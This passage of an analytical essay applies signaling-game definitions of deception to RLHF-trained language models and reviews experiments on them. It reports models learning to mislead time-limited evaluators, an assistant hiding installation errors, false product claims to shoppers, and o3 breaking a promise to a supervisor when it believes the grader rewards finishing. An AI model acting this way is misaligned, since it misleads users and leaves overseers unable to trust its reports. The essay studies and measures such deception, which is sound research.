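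The reward is a reasonable choice for the sender's payoff. Training makes outputs that score above average more common, and Fallis and Lewis accept this kind of reinforcement as evidence that a misleading signal is not accidental. But a model gets no reward after training ends, so the reward explains only how the model came to behave as it does. Taylor and Bergen instead use the goal in the model's prompt. That goal can differ from what training rewarded. For example, a prompt may tell a model to sell a house even if its training never rewarded sales.

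The baseline determines which payoffs count as gains. Cheng and You reward the sender with its payoff minus what it would have received if the receiver had acted on the prior. The amount subtracted is the same for every message the sender could send in a given situation, so it affects which messages count as successful persuasion but not which message earns the most. A trained model can also be compared with the same model before training, a baseline that biologists rarely have.

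### A confident tone that spreads

In an invented example, a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly. A rater sees each answer but cannot check it. The rater gains 3 by approving a correct answer, loses 7 by approving a wrong one, and gets 0 by rejecting an answer. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, approving is better when

3p − 7(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 0.7. Without further information, the rater is only 60 percent confident and rejects every answer.

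The model's tone provides further information. Before training, a confident tone accompanies 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | confident) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.8.

The rater therefore approves confident answers. A hesitant answer has only a 0.3 probability of being correct, so the rater rejects it.

Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for each approval and training changes only its tone. After training, the model uses the confident tone for all correct answers and 90 percent of wrong ones. The next table compares the results when the rater still trusts the tone as before and when the rater adjusts to the new frequencies. In the last column, the model uses the confident tone for every answer.

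| | Before training | After training, rater unadjusted | After training, rater adjusted | Tone universal, rater adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "correct" after a confident tone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "wrong" after a confident tone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy lost when the answer is wrong, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Answers approved | 60% | 96% | none | none |
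| Rater's average payoff | 0.60 | −0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Information in the tone, in bits | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The log rule measures the rater's loss of accuracy. When an answer is wrong, a rater who hasn't heard the tone assigns a probability of 0.4 to its being wrong. For an unadjusted rater, the confident tone lowers this to 0.2, a loss of log2(0.4/0.2) = 1 bit. The confident tone also meets all of Skyrms's conditions on the full-information baseline, because it raises the probability of a false state, the model gets an approval that an informed rater would have refused, and the rater loses 7 instead of getting 0.

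This loss was already 1 bit before training, but it became more frequent as confident wrong answers rose from 12 to 36 percent of all answers. A score for a single signal in a single state doesn't reflect this increase, so evaluators need to report it with the signal's frequency.

When an answer is wrong, the confident tone lowers an adjusted rater's probability that it is wrong only from 0.4 to 0.375, a loss of 0.09 bits. The rater gives a confidently worded answer a 62.5 percent chance of being right and stops approving such answers. The model no longer benefits, so the tone is not deceptive on Skyrms's definition. If the model uses the tone for every answer, the tone carries no information and the measured loss is zero.

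The same model can thus score 1 bit or 0.09 bits, depending on whether its receivers have adapted. For adapted receivers, the score also falls as the practice spreads. If all correct answers and a share q of wrong ones are confident, the loss on a confident wrong answer is

log2[(0.6 + 0.4q) / q].

This is 1.26 bits when q is 0.3, 0.09 bits when it is 0.9 and zero when it is 1. A developer who tracked only this number could mistake the loss of a useful signal for an improvement in honesty. They could detect the loss by also tracking the rater's average payoff, which falls from 0.60 to 0 even if the rater adjusts perfectly, or the mutual information between tone and correctness, which falls from 0.19 to 0.05 bits. Cheng and You use a similar measure to track how much a sender reveals over several messages.

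The average change in accuracy can also show whether receivers have adapted. After training, 62.5 percent of confident answers are correct. The confident tone improves an unadjusted rater's accuracy by 0.42 bits when the answer is correct and reduces it by 1 bit when the answer is incorrect, an average loss of 0.12 bits. As shown earlier, a receiver who knows the current frequencies cannot lose accuracy on average over all uses of a signal. An average loss is therefore evidence that receivers are relying on outdated or mistaken frequencies.

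### Why approval can wear out a signal

The standard training objective shows how such a change could happen. Lambert gives it as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the original, so a larger β keeps the two closer together. Suppose the rater does not adjust, the answers stay the same, and the original odds of a confident tone depend only on whether the answer is correct. The best policy under this objective then multiplies those odds by e^(1/β) for both correct and wrong answers.

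With β = 0.33, this factor is about 21. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 83 to 1 (99 percent) for correct answers, and from 3 to 7 to about 9 to 1 (90 percent) for wrong answers. These are nearly the figures in the example. The tone becomes less informative because the rater rewards it equally in both cases. The calculation does not require the model to represent the rater's beliefs or aim to change them.

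If the rater always knew the model's habits, the model would do best with a different policy, giving about 64 percent of its wrong answers in a confident tone. That is the highest share at which the rater still approves confident answers, assuming the rater approves when the two choices are exactly tied. The model would then get approval for 86 percent of its answers, compared with 60 percent before training and none if it used that tone for more of its wrong answers.

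This is a case of Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender publicly commits to a signaling policy before it observes the state. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that this model fits text produced by RLHF better than cheap talk, in which signals don't directly affect payoffs and the sender makes no commitment. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk for language models that give advice, because these models respond after seeing the relevant information and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify.

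Each side is partly right. A finished model's policy is fixed because its probabilities for each prompt no longer change. This gives users time to learn the policy, but they may not learn it, since they cannot inspect it directly. The reward model in training may have even less information about the policy. For measuring deception, which economic model is right matters less than whether the receiver's probabilities match the policy in use.

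### When the rater sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for raters who cannot see everything a model does. In one example, a software assistant has to install a program and can hide error messages. The rater sees only a log. If the log contains no message about the program, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the rater considers the second possibility unlikely enough, training favors hiding errors. The signal here is a missing log line, so an analysis of only the model's statements would overlook it.

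Lang and colleagues compare how good the model's behavior looks to the rater with how good it is. They average the rater's overestimates and underestimates separately. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to another policy if it increases the average overestimate and looks better to the rater overall.

This applies to the confident tone if a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Before training, the rater's average overestimate and underestimate are both 0.18, so they cancel out and the rater's estimate matches the true accuracy of 60 percent. After training, the unadjusted rater's average overestimate is 0.30 and the average underestimate is 0.12, so 78 percent of the answers seem correct when only 60 percent still are. This is deceptive inflation relative to the original model.

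Once the rater adjusts, both averages are about 0.23 and the apparent quality returns to 0.60, so there is no deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true performance are equal on average if the rater knows the policy and the environment and reasons by Bayes' rule, though they consider this case unrealistic. Even after the rater adjusts, the average overestimate is higher than before training, and it reaches 0.24 when the tone is universal. Unlike the loss in bits, it does not fall as the tone spreads, because it measures how far the rater is from the truth without subtracting the error the rater would have made anyway.

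Lang and colleagues also prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what actually happens, with no random noise, a policy that looks best to the rater but is not must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both, relative to a truly best policy. Overjustification means reducing the rater's underestimates in a way that worsens real performance, as when an assistant produces a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation succeeded. A skeptical rater can therefore discourage deceptive inflation but encourage overjustification.

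### Deception as the listener's regret

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, offer a definition that one can use directly in training. A speaker, Sam, is selling a house to a listener, Luca, and can describe some of its features. Luca starts with a prior belief about the house, updates it according to an assumed model of how Sam speaks, and then decides whether to arrange a visit. The measure of deception is Luca's regret:

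regret = expected reward from acting on the prior − expected reward after the communication.

Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, meaning that Luca would have done better without talking to Sam. Sam is altruistic if the regret is negative and neutral if it is zero.

The reward in this formula can be either the outcome of Luca's decision or the accuracy of Luca's beliefs. The definition can therefore cover true statements that mislead, as well as false ones that bring the listener closer to the truth. The two kinds of regret can have opposite signs. When an amphibious female sends signal 1 of the pooling code, for example, the male's regret is positive for outcome and negative for belief. Abdulhai and colleagues leave open a related case, in which the listener's beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate about the features that matter for the decision.

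The study compared both kinds of regret with ordinary judgments by asking 50 people to rate the deceptiveness of conversations in three settings: a house sale, nutrition advice and small talk between colleagues. In all three, the ratings correlated more strongly with regret in belief than with regret in outcome (0.67 against 0.34 for the house sale). A combination of the two correlated most strongly, at 0.70, 0.37 and 0.48, though some improvement is unsurprising because the combination was learned by regression. The results support including the listener's beliefs in a measure of deception, but the weaker correlations outside the house sale suggest that people also respond to something else.

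In the rater example, acting on the prior means rejecting every answer, which gives a payoff of 0. The unadjusted rater's average regret in outcome is −0.60 before training and 0.72 afterward, so the model changes from altruistic to deceptive. If we count only wrong answers, the model was already deceptive before training, with an average regret of 2.1, which training raises to 6.3. Once the rater adjusts and rejects everything, regret is zero for both correct and wrong answers, so the model counts as neutral.

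Regret can also be measured against full information. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which models a victim whose opponent can anticipate its reasoning, describes regret as the gap between the victim's result and that of the best decision with full information, although it approximates the latter with a more sophisticated agent. A fully informed rater would average 1.8 by approving all correct answers and no others. Against this baseline, the rater's regret is 1.2 before training, 2.52 afterward and 1.8 once the rater adjusts. It stays above 1.2 because the rater has lost a useful signal. However, regret would also be 1.8 if the model had never indicated its confidence, which few people would call deception.

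*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same vocabulary differently. It defines "deceptive regret" as the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, whether or not the change is toward the truth. The paper's new measure, belief misalignment, accounts for direction: it is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before it. A separate language model estimates the beliefs of a naive listener, who has no reason to suspect the speaker. The measure therefore corresponds to the unadjusted rater and does not show what an experienced user would believe.

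The 2024 definition also does not require the speaker to benefit. If Sam misremembers the number of bathrooms and Luca wastes an afternoon on a visit, the regret is positive, so Sam's honest mistake counts as deception. Ward and colleagues' definition, which uses structural causal games, requires intent. For a model trained by RLHF, one could instead add Skyrms's condition that the speaker benefits, and check whether training rewarded the misleading output. The confident tone on wrong answers would then count as deception while a rater who had not yet adjusted still approved it, but a confident mistake that the rater always rejected would not.

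## What experiments on language models show under these definitions

The rater in the invented example approved wrong answers because they kept trusting the model's tone after it had changed. Several experiments have looked for similar effects in real models, but most measure only some of Skyrms's conditions, and few measure what receivers believed before the signal.

### Wrong answers that people approve

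*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied evaluators with limited time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could test it.

The models learned from automatic rewards that imitated human judgments. For the questions, one reward came from people's judgments of similar arguments and another from chatbot users' general preferences. The table compares the models before and after this training.

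| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and people accepted wrong outputs far less often. This supports the view that misleading arguments became more common because training rewarded outputs for looking right. The model also benefits relative to the full-information baseline, since an evaluator who knew the answer was wrong would have rejected it.

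The evaluators' pay directly measures their loss. They earned $3 for each correct judgment on the questions and $1.50 for each incorrect one, so average pay in the first row of the table fell from about $2.36 to $2.12 per question. That is less than the $2.25 they would have averaged by ignoring the passage and the argument and tossing a coin.

It is less clear how far each argument misled the evaluators, because the experiment did not record their confidence before they read it. If they considered both answers equally likely at first, then whenever they approved a wrong answer, they had moved away from the truth. But they also had the passage, which may have made one answer seem more likely before they read the argument. The confidence they stated afterward is not a reliable probability either, since the pay scheme for evaluating programs discouraged them from answering "50 percent".

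### False claims about products

The probabilities are easier to calculate in a shopping experiment from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant helps a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information confirms that the product has the feature, rules it out, or leaves it unspecified, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed.

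The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after training on simulated shoppers' feedback. The last two columns give the probability of each state after the assistant claims that the feature is present, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Assistant's information | Claims feature is present, before | Claims feature is present, after | Probability given the claim, before | Probability given the claim, after |
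|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Training made false claims about absent features almost six times as common, but each claim became less misleading to a shopper who knows the assistant's current habits. Before training, the claim lowered the shopper's probability of "absent" from 0.33 to 0.10, a loss of 1.76 bits under the log rule. After training, it lowered the probability only to 0.27, a loss of 0.30 bits. The mutual information between the assistant's claims and the information it had also fell, from 0.47 to 0.11 bits, so the claims became less informative, as the confident tone had.

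For a shopper who still expected the old habits, a claim that the feature is present would reduce accuracy by 0.36 bits, averaged over the three states. A receiver who knows the current frequencies cannot have such an average loss.

For unspecified features, whether the claim is misleading depends on how we define the states. After training, the claim raises the probability of "unspecified" slightly, from 0.333 to 0.338, so it does not mislead an adapted shopper under the log or Brier rule, even though the assistant has no basis for the claim. If we combine "unspecified" and "absent" into one state, "no evidence of the feature", the claim lowers that state's probability from 0.67 to 0.61 and is misleading again.

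Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these estimates and the model's claims. It rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the model still had information it had stopped reporting. This matters for a signaling analysis because the sender has to observe the state. But the index does not measure deception, because a model that always claimed the opposite of what it treated as true would score close to zero.

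More than 80 percent of the trained model's responses got the highest rating. The shoppers' utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price. Responses that misled through selective but literally true statements were associated with a drop in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterward. For unsupported claims, the drop after training was 0.53. These drops are regression estimates, so they may partly reflect other differences between the conversations. Still, they are a reason not to limit a measure of deception to false statements.

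### Ratings before and after shoppers learn the truth

In a related experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two shopping assistants on 200 people. One was trained on ratings given right after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the evaluator during training for both assistants.

Each participant asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and could return it. Everyone rated the assistant again.

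| Assistant learned from | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Whether the first assistant benefited depends on the baseline. Its rating fell by more than a point once people knew the truth, so it gained from their ignorance. This comparison is close to the full-information baseline, except that people learned the truth only after acting. But the first assistant gained a negligible 0.05 points compared with the more honest assistant. The simulated evaluator had rewarded misleading answers during training, but real people liked both assistants about equally.

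The participants could have guaranteed themselves a utility of 0 by buying nothing, so a receiver who responds optimally should never average less than 0. An average of −0.16 suggests that people trusted the assistant too much. With about 100 people per assistant, chance could explain an average this close to zero, but it could not plausibly explain the difference between the two assistants.

### Conversations with a simulated listener

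Abdulhai and colleagues measured beliefs more directly, but in a simulated listener. They calculated belief misalignment, the measure introduced earlier, from the listener's errors about several features:

misalignment = (final total error − initial total error) / number of the speaker's turns.

One study tested eight models in a house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and a bargaining game. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the size of the change in beliefs, and 0.67 with a judge model's count of deceptive statements. By that count, about 26 percent of turns were deceptive even though the prompts did not ask for deception.

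Training Llama-3.1-70B to follow instructions raised its misalignment score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house sale but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in nutrition advice. This difference would fit the sender-benefit condition, since misleading the listener may help to sell a house but not to improve someone's diet.

The raw measure is negative when a conversation makes the listener's beliefs more accurate, but the published scores run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means no change, and the average score of 0.41 would mean that listeners usually ended up slightly closer to the truth. Comparisons between models would still hold, but a percentage reduction in the score would be hard to interpret.

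Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a penalty in reinforcement learning for the house sale. Their best result was a misalignment score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following model, which they report as a 77.6 percent reduction. The task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, but a model trained only to maximize that reward also got 0.40. Training another model on filtered examples reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the reward at 0.52. The experiment therefore shows that training can make conversations less misleading, but not that misleading the buyer benefited the seller. It did not report what the buyers lost.

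### When a message does not match an act

Taylor and Bergen gave 18 models games with explicit payoffs. In their version of Matching Pennies, the model and an opponent each choose A or B. The model gets 20 points if the choices match, and the opponent gets 20 if they differ. The model chooses in secret and then sends a message, after which the opponent is supposed to choose. Taylor and Bergen counted a mismatch when the message named the option the model had not chosen.

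Each model played each version of the game 144 times. Eleven of the 18 models produced more mismatches in Matching Pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero. Eleven also produced more mismatches when the opponent had not yet chosen and the message could still affect that choice. A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced mismatches in eight models.

A mismatch can meet Skyrms's definition, depending on how common mismatches are. Suppose the model chooses A and B equally often and its message is false 30 percent of the time. A false message lowers the probability of the model's actual choice from 0.5 to 0.3. An opponent who knows these frequencies should still believe the message, so the model wins exactly when the message is false, getting 20 instead of 0 while the opponent gets 0 instead of 20.

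However, messages that are false half the time carry no information and cannot mislead an opponent who has adapted to them. The highest mismatch rates in the experiment were around 50 percent, which Taylor and Bergen note is what one would expect when one ideally rational player faces another. The models with the most mismatches may therefore mislead an experienced opponent least.

Definitions that require false content give a different result if the message has its ordinary English meaning, because "I chose B" is then false whenever the model chose A, however often this happens. That meaning cannot come from the game under either functional content or Skyrms and Barrett's common-interest rule, because the players' interests are strictly opposed. It has to come from how people use such sentences elsewhere. Searcy and Nowicki's definition fits the mismatches best, since it requires only that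 the response would benefit the sender and would be appropriate if the message were true.

The experiment also included Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if both choose A, while B guarantees 10 points. In 244 trials, a model announced A but chose B, and in 66 it announced B but chose A. Taylor and Bergen suggest that announcing A and choosing B could be self-protective. The protection comes from choosing B, which earns 10 points whatever the partner does, so the false message gains the model nothing. It could mislead and harm the partner, who would get 0 instead of 10 by believing it and choosing A, but it fails Skyrms's benefit condition.

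No opponent received any of the messages. The payoffs show what the model would have gained from a receiver who believed them, so under a definition that requires deception to succeed, the experiment measured only attempts.

### Vague impostors

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) used receivers that did respond. They ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with agents based on Llama 3.2. A few players are impostors who secretly eliminate the other players, called the crew. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject.

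A classifier labeled 91.2 percent of deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2 percent as outright falsehoods, and 0.7 percent as concealment. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), but no type of deception predicted which side won.

These categories describe the wording of statements, not their effect on beliefs. An impostor's vague statement misleads the crew only if it makes them think the speaker is less likely to be an impostor. If crew members are equally vague, the vagueness carries no information about the speaker's role. One could test this by comparing how often each group is vague, as the study's figures allow for another feature of speech. Proposals and instructions made up 98.1 percent of impostors' statements and 99.3 percent of the crew's, while factual assertions, including denials, made up 1.7 percent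 of impostors' statements and 0.5 percent of the crew's.

In a game with one impostor among four players who speak equally often, a proposal at these rates lowers the probability that the speaker is the impostor from 25 percent to 24.8 percent, while a factual assertion raises it to 53 percent. An adapted crew would therefore learn almost nothing from most of what an impostor said, and would become more suspicious of an impostor who offered an explanation.

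The results do not show that equivocating helps the sender, but they do not rule it out. Impostors may equivocate most when they are already under suspicion and likely to lose, which could hide any benefit. Testing this would require comparing how the other players vote when equally suspected impostors give vague or specific answers.

### Whether reward is the sender's payoff

In most of these studies, the sender's benefit is a reward, a rating or a score in a game. Training can make a misleading output more common without the model representing the reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also act on what they believe is rewarded.

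Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each further on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task.

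| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined harmless preferences about programming style at four stages of training. On average across 14 tests, the models increasingly followed the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, leaders or the law, though the trend was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Conflicts that did not involve the grader produced little or no such change.

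These results strengthen the case for treating reward as the sender's payoff. When the documents reversed what the grader and OpenAI's leaders wanted, the late version's behavior reversed too, and in both cases it mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. Reward therefore helps explain the model's individual choices, as a payoff does for a rational player, as well as how its habits developed.

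But the experiment manipulated beliefs about reward, and the model received no reward for its choices in the test. A model with no concept of a grader could still acquire a misleading habit because the habit scored well. So a low reward-seeking score would not show that reward was the wrong payoff to use. The results are also limited to versions of one model without safety training, and to particular kinds of tests.

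The experiment provides less evidence about the supervisor. Because the task required the promise in every run, the promise carried no information about whether the model would keep it. A supervisor who knew how often the model broke the promise would learn nothing from it and would not be misled, however high that rate was. A supervisor who trusted the promise would be misled, but the experiment did not measure anyone's trust or losses.

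### What the experiments seldom measure

The next table lists the evidence for each condition. For systematic use, it gives the kind of repetition in each study.

| Study | Misleading | Sender benefit | Receiver cost | Systematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Approval of wrong outputs, without prior beliefs | Approval | Lower pay | 250 questions per task |
| Liang and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* | Claims compared with the truth | Ratings | Lower utility | 3,600 scenarios |
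| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS* | Inferred from purchases and ratings | Only against full information | Lower utility, regret | 10 scenarios, many shoppers |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Beliefs of a simulated listener | No clear evidence | Not reported | Many conversations |
| Taylor and Bergen | Assumes a credulous opponent | From the payoffs | From the payoffs | 144 trials per condition |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Type of wording | No link to winning | Not measured separately | 1,100 games |
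| Højmark and colleagues | Broken promises | Believed reward | Not measured | About 300 runs per condition |

Only Abdulhai and colleagues estimated the receiver's beliefs before the signal, and their receiver was a language model. Experiments with people could do this with little more than an extra question, asking evaluators which answer they favor after reading the passage but before reading the model's argument. Comparing that answer with their final one would separate arguments that misled people from arguments that failed to correct a mistake they had already made.

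The experiments with people also gave participants little chance to adapt. Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators which model had produced an output, and each shopper in *RLHS* dealt with a single scenario. This design is sensible for comparing models, but regular users of an assistant can learn from their bad purchases. An experiment that measures adaptation would have to let the same people use one model repeatedly and learn after each use whether it was right. Most of the studies also used models that are small or outdated by the standards of late 2026, so the rates they report do not describe current assistants.

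Receivers who gain overall from a sometimes misleading model are also easy to overlook. The trained assistant in *Machine Bullshit* claimed that the feature was present for 97.8 percent of products that had it and 67.9 percent of those that lacked it. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all products have the feature, that buying a suitable one is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, and that the assistant always knows which is which. A shopper who buys whenever the assistant says the feature is present gets an average of

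0.5 × 0.978 − 0.5 × 0.679 ≈ 0.15

per product, compared with 0 from ignoring the assistant. The false claims still mislead this shopper, since they lower the probability that the product is unsuitable from 0.5 to 0.41. But trusting the assistant is better than ignoring it, as it is for the male in the pooling code.

This result depends on how common suitable products are. Trusting the assistant benefits the shopper as long as between about 41 and 94 percent of products have the feature. If only 30 percent do, a shopper who trusts the assistant would gain an average of 0.18 per product before its training and lose 0.18 per product after it.
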